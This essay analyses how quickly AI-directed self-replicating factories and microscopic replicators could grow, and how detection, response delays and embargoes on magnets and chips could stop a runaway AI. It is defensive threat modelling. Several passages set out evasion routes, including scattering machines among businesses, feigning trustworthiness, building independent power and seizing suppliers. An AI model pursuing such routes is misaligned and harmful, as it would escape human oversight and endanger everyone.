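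Full automation is the assumption that matters most. Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could do the remaining tasks. This is a good answer to the economic objection, but it also means that people could stop the whole system by refusing to do those tasks, if they knew which ones they were and enough people refused. To be safe from its former owners, an AI would need to automate those tasks before they objected.

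Advanced chips might also hold growth back. A reader of Binder's first post thought they could well be the main bottleneck, because chip factories are extremely complex and take years to build. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital a robot economy needs, and that building more plants could make up for long lead times. Binder acknowledged not having studied the question in detail. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* points out that only one company makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. Chip makers also have to run real wafers through a factory to find out why some chips fail, and better analysis doesn't remove that step.

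The tables are in dollars, so a lithography machine looks the same in them as any other $300 million of machinery, even though only one company knows how to build it. The objection therefore seems strong for the first few doublings, but it is weaker over a decade. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, also expect limits on how fast chip manufacturing can expand, but they attribute these to a shortage of skilled people, which capable AI would relieve.

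Binder's figure is a maximum and is of little use for predicting what will happen. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is. That seems right about the calculation, though Binder argues separately that an explosion is likely because countries and companies would compete to grow. Other forecasters still disagree widely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* rejects the explosive forecasts and differs from them by orders of magnitude, but it still predicts a large acceleration.

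The maximum is the more useful number for planning how to stop a runaway AI, because a plan that works against the fastest plausible growth also works against slower growth. But the calculation assumes that everyone in the economy cooperates. An AI that expanded against people's wishes would have trouble getting land, permits and suppliers, and would probably grow more slowly for as long as it needed them.

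### Feynman's five-week factory

The strongest reason to doubt that a doubling time of one year is anywhere near the fastest possible comes from the engineer Carl Feynman. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) proposes a small factory called an Autofac, about a metre long, wide and high and weighing 50 kilograms. It would contain a small two-armed robot with a lathe, a milling machine, an oven and other tools, and an AI in a distant data centre would control it over WiFi. Somebody would feed in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and about five weeks later a second Autofac would be ready.

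Feynman began with an ordinary machine shop and estimated, from the price and weight of its tools, that one machinist would need about a year to build another. A professional machinist he asked agreed. He then made three adjustments. The Autofac's tools are a fifth of normal size, and a machine whose parts move at the same speed over a fifth of the distance finishes five times sooner. The robot never rests, which makes it four times faster. It is also clumsier than a person, which makes it half as fast. The result is

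1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year,

or a little over five weeks.

Feynman's starting point, a year for a full-sized workshop, is close to the other two estimates. Most of the difference between the estimates comes from making everything smaller, which Binder's tables don't include because they describe industry at its present size. Small factories could still lead to large products, because an Autofac could build a slightly larger Autofac, which could build a larger one still. The quickest plan would therefore be to multiply at the smallest size and scale up at the end.

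One reader of *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* asked whether each generation of machines would be less precise than the last. Feynman replied that toolmakers had worked out between 1750 and 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones. Another reader said that modern shops depend on hard carbide cutting bits. Feynman answered that an Autofac could cut, harden and resharpen steel bits, as machinists used to do. A third argued that replacing modern materials with older ones would make the factory less efficient, since industry had adopted the modern ones for good reasons. Feynman accepted the loss because a simpler factory could copy itself sooner.

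The estimate of a year's work is less certain. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a post discussing Feynman's proposal, guessed that reproducing a machine shop would take about five years of work, even excluding the parts it cannot make. With Feynman's adjustments, that would lengthen the doubling time from five weeks to six months. Feynman also acknowledges that motors and ovens do not work as well when scaled down.

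Nobody has built an Autofac, and Feynman expected it to take many years of effort. Each copy would also need about a kilogram of electronics and other imported parts that an Autofac could not make. Five weeks is therefore best treated as the doubling time a good design might achieve if someone else supplied those parts. But no physical law seems to rule it out, and the commenter's more pessimistic figure is still twice as fast as the one-year estimates.

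### What people would see

Robots would be a small part of a robot economy's output. In the fastest-growing mix in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, they account for 1.4 per cent of output and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Construction, machinery and basic metals account for 43 per cent, so building sites and metalworks would be more useful signs of such an economy.

At full size, robot factories would be at least as hard to hide as large data centres. A complex that doubled every year and started out using one gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need a second gigawatt within a year and two more the year after. Satellites would show the construction, and trains or lorries would have to bring ore, cement and steel.

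A population of Autofacs would start much smaller. The table uses Feynman's figures of 3 kilowatts and 60 kilograms of material per copy, with ten doublings a year.

| Autofacs | Time since the first one | Electricity | Material for the next doubling | Floor area if packed side by side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 3 kilowatts | 60 kilograms | 1 square metre |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 3 megawatts | 60 tonnes | 1,000 square metres |
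| 1 million | 2 years | 3 gigawatts | 60,000 tonnes | 1 square kilometre |
| 1 billion | 3 years | 3,000 gigawatts | 60 million tonnes | 1,000 square kilometres |

A thousand Autofacs would fit in a modest warehouse and need about three lorry loads of material every five weeks. Neighbours would probably take them for a metalworking business. A year later there would be a million, using as much electricity as three large reactors produce and receiving about 70 lorry loads a day. An inspector who compared satellite images taken 12 months apart might see a warehouse in the first and a small city in the second. A billion Autofacs would use nearly as much electricity as the whole world does now.

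Their heat would make them detectable at about the same stage. Sheds packed side by side would release 3,000 watts of heat per square metre, about three times the strength of midday sunlight, so they would need large cooling equipment or wide gaps between them. Thermal cameras on civilian satellites such as Landsat can distinguish areas about 100 metres across. A group of 1,000 Autofacs spread over one such area would release 300 watts per square metre, which would be conspicuous on Arctic tundra but ordinary on an industrial estate.

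Putting the machines somewhere remote would therefore do little to hide them. Feynman suggested Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where he estimated that windmills on 400,000 square kilometres of little-used land could power a billion of his machines. At that density, a million machines would need 400 square kilometres. Real wind farms produce roughly a third as much power per square metre as he assumed, so a million would actually need more than 1,000 square kilometres. Few people live there, but rows of windmills on bare rock would be easy to photograph.

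An AI that wanted to avoid attention would do better to spread its machines among existing businesses, much as METR imagined rogue AIs spreading their chips over many small clusters. A hundred Autofacs in a rented industrial unit would draw 300 kilowatts and need six tonnes of material every five weeks. A million would fill 10,000 such units, each needing a lease, a power contract and regular deliveries. Doubling their number would also take 1,000 tonnes of imported parts, so suppliers might notice them long before a satellite did.

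### Recognising a threat and wanting to stop it

A satellite image can show a new factory and roughly how much power it uses, but not who directs the machines inside or where their products go. Ordinary companies also build new plants, and machine-tool makers have always sold to other factories. The clearest sign of a replicator would be a business that kept most of its output to expand itself, which would be easier to see in sales and tax records than in photographs. Even a clear sign may not lead people to act. In June 2026, OpenAI staff received an alert about their agents and let the test continue.

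The early stages might leave no unusual signs. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* notes that an ordinary factory could make the first self-copying machines, or somebody could build them in secret. If a conventional plant built the first 1,000 Autofacs, the population would skip its first ten doublings, and with them the entire year when it was small enough to remove easily.

One commenter on that post thought robot factories would at least be noticeable, since most people who saw robots guarding a factory would become suspicious. But the commenter also expected an AI that needed such factories to behave impeccably and promote them to investors and governments as an extraordinary opportunity. On this view, people would learn whether the AI could be trusted only once the factories could run without human help.

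Because the opportunity would be real, it would be harder to resist than an ordinary deception. By Binder's estimate, a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If a state banned such robots, the factories would move to a neighboring one. If economies doubled yearly, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival and could use that capacity to make weapons. Stopping the spread of robots would require every country to hold out indefinitely. Binder expects that "someone would say yes," so regulation would slow the spread but probably not stop it.

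This argument is persuasive about competition between countries that already have the technology, but less so about how freely the technology would spread, since governments could restrict the sale of advanced chips. Factories also need planning permission and grid connections, so people have several chances to refuse even a profitable project, though they may not want to while the factories are making them richer.

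Growth that people welcome becomes runaway growth only when the people responsible change their minds and it continues anyway. Until then, being able to see the factories helps very little. If a robot industry doubled every year and everyone welcomed it for five years, it would be 32 times its original size when anyone first tried to stop it.

### Six months to respond

Suppose a government recognises a threat when there are 1,000 self-copying factory units, then takes six months to pass a law, agree a plan with other countries and send people in. The six months is an assumption, but the volunteers who fought Conficker needed about ten weeks to organise, and they did not have to pass a law or enter anyone's property. The number of units when the government acts is N × 2^(D/T), where N is the initial 1,000, D is the six-month delay and T is the doubling time. The last column gives the number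 of units it would then have to remove each day to keep the population from growing.

| Doubling time | Units after six months | Removals per day to stop growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years, like the world's robots recently | 1,060 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1 year | 1,410 | 3 |
| 6 months | 2,000 | 8 |
| 5 weeks | About 37,000 | About 730 |

With yearly doubling, the delay makes the task about 40 per cent larger. A government would have time to argue, try one measure, and try another if it failed. A two-year delay would leave it with 4,000 units, which is still manageable. The result is much the same if the doubling time is somewhat longer or shorter, so the disagreement between Forethought's "about a year" and "a few years" matters little here.

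With a five-week doubling time, the population grows 37-fold during the same six months. Its electricity use rises from 3 megawatts to about 110, and a government that had planned for only the original 1,000 units would fail to stop it. Two years of doubling at this rate would produce nearly two billion units, so a shortage of power, steel or imported parts would have slowed the growth before then. To limit growth to what yearly doubling would produce in six months, the government would have to act within two and a half weeks of recognising the threat.

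Instead of removing units one at a time, people could cut the power to a site, which would stop every machine on it. A factory cannot escape over the network as a copied file can. Feynman's design would be even easier to stop, because all the units take their instructions from a remote data centre and would stop working if somebody closed it. An AI that expected resistance would put the computers inside the factories and build its own power supply, but it would still need somebody to sell it the chips.

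## Motors, magnets and chips: what robots cannot yet make for themselves

A robot factory would have to buy more than chips. How much more depends on its closure, the share of itself that it can supply. American engineers worked through that problem more than 40 years ago.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*). A spacecraft would land a 100-tonne "seed" that included mining robots, a chemical plant, workshops and assembly robots. The seed would take one working year, or two calendar years by the study's count, to unpack itself into a disc 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells.

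The team assumed that the factory would then produce 100 tonnes of its own machinery per working year, enough for one copy. If each factory built its copy alone, there would be 512 factories ten working years (20 calendar years) after the landing. If they all worked together on each new copy, there would be more than 12,000, because new machinery would start work sooner. Cooperation would shorten the doubling time from 12 working months to just over eight. These figures are rough, because the team chose the one-year replication time as a trial value and its estimates for the seed's components add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes.

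Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into matter, energy and information. Sunlight would supply the energy. The stored description of the whole factory would take up 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory stick. Running the factory without people was a serious obstacle in 1980, and it is the one that AI might remove. The remaining requirement is matter, meaning the materials and parts.

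Parts are difficult because making one may require a machine that itself contains new parts. Suppose that each part on the list adds an average of r new parts to it. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part then needs

1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − r)

kinds in all. If r is 0.5 the list grows to 2,000, and if r is 0.9 it grows to 10,000. If r is 1 or more the list never ends, and the factory can't achieve closure. Human industry as a whole has closure, since it makes all its own machines, but the study team didn't know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

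Materials impose a separate limit. For each kilogram of product, a factory has to process O / (E × I) kilograms of soil to get enough of a given element, where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. If an element makes up 1 per cent of the product and 0.01 per cent of the soil, and the plant recovers half of it, the factory needs 200 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A shortage of one metal can therefore limit the whole system, even when every other material is abundant.

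*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* cites earlier work on space manufacturing in which 90 to 96 per cent closure seemed attainable. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent, which engineers called "vitamin parts", would have to be supplied from outside. These would be light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The percentages come from designs for factories that made other products, so they may be too optimistic for a factory that has to reproduce all its own tools. The study found no fundamental reason why full closure should be impossible, but nobody has built a system that comes close to it.

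Which parts a machine must get from outside, its "vitamin parts", depends on its surroundings. In a lunar design by the engineer Alex Ellery, ten basic materials would be enough for a whole robotic spacecraft, but the chemical processes would still need common salt from Earth. Anyone who controlled the rockets could stop that machine by withholding salt, but such an embargo would be impossible on Earth, where salt is abundant.

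### How an embargo stops growth

A 100-tonne system that makes 96 per cent of its own mass needs 4 tonnes of imports to build its first copy. Each later doubling needs twice the imports of the one before.

| Doublings | Total mass (tonnes) | Imports for this doubling (tonnes) | Imports so far (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 400 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 64 | 124 |
| 9 | 51,200 | 1,024 | 2,044 |
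| 10 | 102,400 | 2,048 | 4,092 |

A system with starting mass M tonnes and closure c (the fraction of its mass it can make itself) needs M × (1 − c) × (2ⁿ − 1) tonnes of imports to double n times. The tenth doubling needs slightly more imports than the first nine combined.

Stockpiling therefore helps little. If the owner of the original system had stored 1,000 tonnes of imported parts, 250 times what the first copy needs, the parts would run out after just under eight doublings. Another 1,000 tonnes would allow only one more doubling. A large population would run out sooner, even if it had stored as much as it used in the past year. If it had reached 102,400 tonnes and was doubling every year, that stock would last seven months.

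An embargo also avoids the problem of finding the last individuals, which defeated many of the eradication campaigns described earlier. Officials would have to watch the few places that make the missing parts, but they would not have to find the factories. Every factory, including any that nobody knew about, would stop growing once its stock of those parts ran out.

An embargo can tolerate much more leakage when the machine population is large than when it is small, whereas most countermeasures leave more room for error against a small population. If smugglers brought in 40 tonnes of parts a year, the system could use them to build 1,000 tonnes of new machinery, which would increase the population of 102,400 tonnes by less than 1 per cent. The same 40 tonnes would let the original 100-tonne seed double more than three times in a year, if it could work that fast.

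Higher closure would weaken the embargo, though only gradually at first. Raising closure from 96 to 98 per cent halves the imports needed and makes any stockpile last one doubling longer. At 100 per cent, the embargo would have no effect.

### The parts of a humanoid robot

Today's robots are far below 96 per cent closure because people still do most of the work of building them. Some of their parts would be much harder to replace than others.

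Actuators, the units that move the joints, are the most expensive parts of a humanoid robot. Humanoid.guide (2026), an industry report, puts them at 40 to 60 per cent of the total cost of parts. A typical actuator contains an electric motor, which spins fast but weakly, and a gear reducer, which makes the rotation slower and stronger. Some joints instead use a planetary roller screw, in which threaded rollers convert the motor's rotation into straight-line movement.

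The motors need permanent magnets made with rare earths, a group of 17 metals. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that in 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91 per cent. It also makes almost 95 per cent of the magnets themselves, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. Twenty years ago it made about half.

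Building an alternative would take years. Industrial Info (2026) reports the IEA's estimate that meeting demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over the next decade. Processing equipment is another constraint. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* notes that only a handful of companies outside China supply it, often at much higher prices and with long waits.

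The usual neodymium magnets have substitutes, but these have drawbacks. Samarium–cobalt magnets tolerate more heat (up to 350°C, according to IDTechEx's *Rare Earth Magnets 2026-2036*), but samarium is a rare earth too. Motors can also work without permanent magnets if there is room for a bigger motor. An AI that didn't need humanoid robots could bolt larger arms to a factory floor and use far fewer magnets.

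Gear reducers come from more places. According to Humanoid.guide, the Japanese company Nabtesco has 65 per cent of the market for RV gears, a heavy-duty type, and Harmonic Drive Systems, also Japanese, has half the market for harmonic gears, which are lighter and very precise. But Chinese firms have been gaining market share by charging 30 to 70 per cent less. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* names seven companies that can supply reducers for humanoids. These market figures are less reliable than the IEA's, but both sources indicate that several firms in at least two countries could fill an order.

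The table compares the main parts. The times for magnets are based on official plans and investment estimates. The other times are rough judgements, and a determined government might be faster.

| Part | Who supplies it | Time to build an alternative | Possible substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare-earth magnets | China, almost 95 per cent | Four to ten years | Samarium–cobalt magnets; larger motors without magnets |
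| Gear reducers | Two Japanese leaders and at least five other firms | A few years | Cheaper, less precise gears in some joints |
| Roller screws | Specialist engineering firms in several countries | A few years | Ball screws in joints that bear little load |
| Batteries | Mostly China | Several years | Heavier batteries, or a power cable |
| Force and touch sensors | Small suppliers | Unclear, as no large industry makes them yet | Cameras and a clumsier grip |
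| Advanced AI chips | Very few manufacturers | Probably a decade or more | Older chips, or control from a data centre |

Electric cars make several of these parts easier to obtain. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* points out that motors, magnets and precision bearings overlap with what car makers already buy in bulk, whereas force and touch sensors don't. But TrendForce's *Development of China’s Humanoid Robot Industry* finds that shrinking components to fit a robot is far harder than making them to car standards. Because of the overlap, a government that stopped all sales of small motors to keep them from a robot population would also stop its car factories.

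### China's rare-earth controls

A government can restrict the supply of one of these parts, as China did with rare-earth magnets. On 4 April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, it began to require an export licence for seven rare earths and the magnets containing them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot. Neowin's *China export restrictions hit Elon Musk's Optimus robots* also lists samarium, so the controls covered samarium magnets, the obvious substitute, from the start.

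Within three weeks, Elon Musk told investors that the controls had affected production of Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. He said the arms need magnets because their motors have to fit into a small space without overheating (McKenna, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla will have ‘thousands’ of Optimus robots*). China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use. A lawyer in Shanghai expected licences for American buyers to take at least six months, while Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) refers to weeks of delay.

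Musk still promised thousands of robots by the end of 2025. By October 2026, Tesla had only begun early production on a line designed for a million robots a year, and had delayed customer deliveries until about the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). By then Musk was blaming the robot's hands, durability and AI. The magnet shortage may have delayed Tesla by some months, but that's hard to separate from the delay the company would probably have had anyway.

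Other manufacturers provide clearer evidence. The IEA reports that some companies outside China had to cut production in 2025, and that supplies later recovered. The controls took effect within weeks, much faster than anybody could open a new mine, and without China inspecting any foreign factories. They were also far milder than an embargo on a runaway AI would have to be, since China was still willing to sell to buyers who met its conditions.

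In October 2025 China extended its export controls to five more rare earths, some processing equipment and lithium-battery technology. It also claimed control over goods made abroad with Chinese material. *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025) describes this claim as covering products with even a trace of such material. After a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, China suspended these additions for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The licences introduced in April 2025 were never suspended, and exporters still need them (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

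China has also moved towards blocking named buyers. In June 2026 it put ten American companies on its export control list, including the operator of the only rare-earth mine in the United States, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. In July it barred exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 14 European organisations (Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026)). This approach does less damage to everyone else, but it requires knowing who the buyers are. An AI that bought through shell companies would be hard to list, so the general licensing system would work better against it.

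Even severe export restrictions let some material through. Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, links to a report that Japan's imports of dysprosium raw material fell by 82 per cent in the first half of 2026. If a robot population that had been doubling yearly lost 82 per cent of an essential import and had no stockpile, its continuous growth rate would fall from 69 to about 12 per cent a year, and it would need at least five and a half years to double, or longer if the supply stayed fixed while the population grew.

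### Chips and the machines that make them

Advanced chips are an even tighter choke point than magnets. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the necessary lithography machines, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the chips. China's robot makers dominate much of the rest of the supply chain but still depend on AI chips and software from the American company Nvidia, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*.

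The supply of chip materials is also concentrated, and China controls part of it. The IEA notes that refining gallium to the purity needed for some chips relies on only one or two equipment suppliers. In 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027 (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). The two countries can therefore obstruct each other's production.

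Robots can do without the best chips more easily than an AI can. Many companies make ordinary chips that are good enough to control a motor, and a data centre can plan for thousands of robots and send them instructions by radio. Cutting off advanced chips would mainly limit how many robots the AI could direct well. Chips are also easier to smuggle than almost anything else a factory needs, because they are light and valuable.

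### When the spare parts stop

An embargo stops a robot population from growing, but existing robots keep working until they break. The population then shrinks at the rate that its irreplaceable parts fail.

Current humanoids might not last long. Musk said Tesla still had to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. If robots fail at random at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, their average lifespan determines how fast the population shrinks.

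| Average life of a robot | Share left after one year | Time until 1 per cent are left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | About 6 in a million | 4.6 months |
| 1 year | 37% | 4.6 years |
| 10 years | 90% | 46 years |

An embargo would quickly remove a population of robots like today's, but it would take decades to remove one whose robots were as durable as good industrial machinery.

Robots that can repair each other would last much longer than these figures suggest. If a robot has 30 joints that each last ten years on average, the first will fail after about four months on average, so without repairs half of such robots would stop working in less than three months. But a broken robot still has 29 good joints. If working robots stripped broken ones for parts, the number of working robots would fall only as fast as the supply of good joints, by about 10 per cent a year, and half would still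 be working after seven years. This assumes that joints are easy to swap and that robots have the dexterity to do it.

Smuggling would limit how far the population declines. In the earlier example, the 102,400-tonne population contains about 4,100 tonnes of imported parts. If a tenth of those fail each year, it needs about 410 tonnes of replacements. Smugglers who bring in 40 tonnes a year could keep only about 10,000 tonnes of machinery running, so the population would shrink to that size. An embargo on its own is therefore likely to leave a smaller population that is no longer growing but that people would still have to find.

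The delay could also be dangerous, because an AI that knew its robots were wearing out would have a reason to use them while they still worked, perhaps to seize the factories that made the missing parts.

### When could AI do without people?

Human workers are also an input. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debate when AI will no longer need them. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI as one that could keep growing its own population if every human died. It would have to run the mines, power stations, chip factories and repair shops itself, which amounts to full closure.

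Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly the AI that controls them, which is improving quickly, and that companies already make thousands of usable robot bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are far behind. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and their skin heals when cut. A prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days can't replace someone who can work for 30 years. Even with a good prototype, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce the hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots needed.

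Lee cites machines that worked well but still spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along pavements, seemed ready to be everywhere, but they still aren't. Lee suspects that maintenance and thin profits held them back. A runaway AI might care less about profit, but it would still need labour to repair its robots.

Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but never write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating such work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting. The profit argument seems strong for chip factories,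 where demand is enormous, but it is weaker for obscure suppliers further up the chain, where Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over.

Lee also stresses that the remaining human tasks are scattered across many places. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables, and be present at a particular mine in Chile when a machine jams. A robot may do 99 per cent of each job, but the last 1 per cent needs a person on site. Lee therefore expects that large numbers of people will still be needed long after robots do most of the work.

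Optimus's problems fit both accounts, since Musk named the AI, the hands and durability among them. A Tesla engineer singled out the hand as one of the hardest pieces of hardware, which favours Lee for now. Lee and Cotra agree on what would change their minds. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if the number of humanoids rose quickly while they became cheaper and easier to repair, and Cotra would expect it later if robotics stagnated.

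The number of people a runaway AI still needs matters more for stopping it than whether it is fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of workers currently sustain the world's AI. If they were unwilling, no AI could coerce or bribe them all. If an AI needed only a few thousand people, it could rely on coerced or willing helpers, who wouldn't need special skills because the AI could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Lee accepts that an AI could run a society in this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, but doubts that thousands would be enough or that people would put up with it. By Cotra's reasoning, an AI's need for human labour would stop being a dependable check on it well before that need disappeared.

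### Who would have to refuse

The main objection to relying on choke points is that the people who control them must agree to use them and do so before the AI finds a replacement.

China's magnet controls apply only to exports, so they would not affect a robot population inside China, which has the world's largest stock of industrial robots and a government that subsidises humanoids. Stopping that population would require the Chinese government to act or other countries to embargo chips. A single country can stop a robot population by refusing to export a part only if the part has no substitute and the AI's factories are in another country. China has also used its controls as a bargaining tool, tightening and suspending them during talks. A government that expects something in return for each licence might keep approving sales to a profitable robot company for a long time before it saw a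 reason to stop.

The cost would also discourage early action. The IEA, cited by BOFIT, estimates that full enforcement of China's restrictions would put about $6.5 trillion of annual production in other countries at risk. A complete embargo would hurt car makers, wind-farm builders and hospitals long before it stopped all the robots.

Governments are working to remove these choke points for reasons unrelated to AI. In June 2026, the G7 countries agreed that by 2030 no single country outside the group should supply more than 60 per cent of their rare earths and magnets. Chinese companies are also reducing their reliance on foreign components. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* reports that the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, no longer contains any American parts. These are sensible precautions against a hostile rival, but a supply chain that can withstand a rival's embargo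 would also withstand one meant to stop a runaway AI.

An AI could speed up the search for substitutes. The ten-year estimate for magnets assumes human engineers, ordinary construction times and investors who want a return. An AI with a growing robot workforce could accept expensive, low-quality magnets or design motors that need none. It could also keep buying hard-to-make parts openly until it was ready to make them itself. An embargo would have to start before then to be effective, when it might seem unjustified.

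Choke points therefore seem most useful in the years when robots can do most jobs but still depend on a few suppliers and many people. Nobody knows how long that period will last. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain that sustains AI, count the people each step still needs, and update the count every year. If somebody also tracked the number of suppliers for each part, governments could see which choke points were disappearing while they still had time to use them.

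## Microscopic replicators: fast growth and the heat it gives off

An embargo can stop a robot factory that depends on magnets from outside suppliers. A replicator small enough to live on leaves, air or seawater would have no suppliers to cut off, and it could multiply far faster than any factory.

### Why small things copy themselves faster

Small machines can copy themselves faster because their parts have less far to travel, as with Feynman's Autofac, and because they absorb material faster for their weight. Halving the width of a sphere cuts its surface to a quarter and its weight to an eighth, so each gram has twice as much surface to absorb through. If the sphere has to take in its own weight to make a copy, it finishes in half the time. Freitas calculates that a hypothetical airborne machine made mostly of carbon, with a radius of one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre), would need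 about 12,300 seconds to collect enough carbon dioxide for a copy. A machine with a tenth of that radius would need a tenth of the time.

Living things loosely follow the same pattern. In the table, the bacteria figure comes from Freitas, and the fly and rat figures come from Forethought. The fly figure assumes that every egg survives, so one pair becomes 202 adults in eight days.

| Replicator | Doubling time in good conditions | Time for 40 doublings, about a trillionfold increase |
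| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest bacteria | 15–20 minutes | 10–13 hours |
| Fruit flies | About 1.2 days | 7 weeks |
| Duckweed | About 2 days | 11 weeks |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | 4.6 years |
| Robot factories (estimate) | About 1 year | 40 years |

Forethought expects microscopic machines that assemble a wide range of products to arrive in a third and last stage, after AI-directed workers and robot factories. The amount of physical labour could then double in days or weeks. One argument for this speed is that the fall in robot costs described earlier would continue. Forethought estimates that a twentieth of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots that each used as much energy as a human body, a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. If the doubling time fell tenfold with every thousandfold increase in numbers, it would drop from a year to a few hours by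 that point. This extrapolation is very uncertain, since the cautious version gives a few days and the aggressive one less than a second.

Fruit flies are better evidence because they show that populations of animals with brains can double within days, but flies can only make more flies. Forethought acknowledges that nobody can program a fly's brain the way they can program a computer chip.

Some readers of the research note think engineered organisms could get round this. They imagine breeding a huge mass of small, fast-growing creatures and then merging them, through something like an insect's metamorphosis, into large "biorobots" that could build mines and factories. Such creatures would not need a worldwide supply chain. However, metamorphosis rebuilds a single animal, and there is no obvious example of millions of animals fusing into a bigger one this way. Larger and more sophisticated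 organisms also generally take longer to reproduce, and it is unclear how the creatures would adapt to changing orders. These objections seem strong against biorobots as the workforce of an economy, but they matter much less for a replicator that only makes copies of itself.

### A machine that eats living matter

Freitas analysed a microscopic replicator in 2000, but no such machine exists. He later helped lead a project that aimed to assemble products atom by atom, but its only experimental team spent ten months getting a few poor images of a diamond surface and then switched to silicon.

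The hypothetical replicator is smaller than a bacterium and builds copies of itself using carbon and energy from living matter, a scenario popularly called "grey goo". Freitas estimates that the simplest version would contain about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. With two arms that each made about a million placements a second, it could build a copy in about 100 seconds.

All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and 23 per cent of that is carbon, so the machines could reach a total of roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Freitas finds the time this would take from

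M = M₀ × e^(t/τ),

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ (tau) is the time a machine needs to build its own mass. Going from one machine to the maximum means growing by a factor of about 7 × 10³², whose natural logarithm is 76. The conversion would therefore take 76 × 100, or 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. This assumes that each new part starts work immediately. If a copy has to be complete before it can do anything, the population doubles every 100 seconds and needs about three hours.

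Freitas then considers what would slow the machines down. Wind would need a month to spread them from a single release site, but only 40 minutes if somebody released them from a million evenly spaced sites.

Scarce elements could have a larger effect. Sulphur makes up 4 to 8 per cent of the machine parts that engineers had designed by then, but only 0.2 per cent of a human body, which Freitas uses to represent living matter. Collecting enough sulphur could make copying take up to 41 times as long, increasing the time from two hours to about three and a half days. But these were early designs, and engineers might find materials that contain less sulphur.

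### The heat calculation

Waste heat is a more restrictive limit. Freitas assumes that the machines give off 100 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram they convert, about as much heat as burning three litres of petrol. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate of

P = A × ε × σ × T⁴.

Here A is the Earth's surface area, T its temperature in kelvin, ε (epsilon) a measure of how well the surface radiates, and σ (sigma) a physical constant. Freitas calculates how slowly the machines would have to work to warm the Earth by only 4°C, which he took to be roughly what climatologists would notice at once:

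1. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, which by itself would keep this simplified Earth at 281 kelvin, or 8°C.
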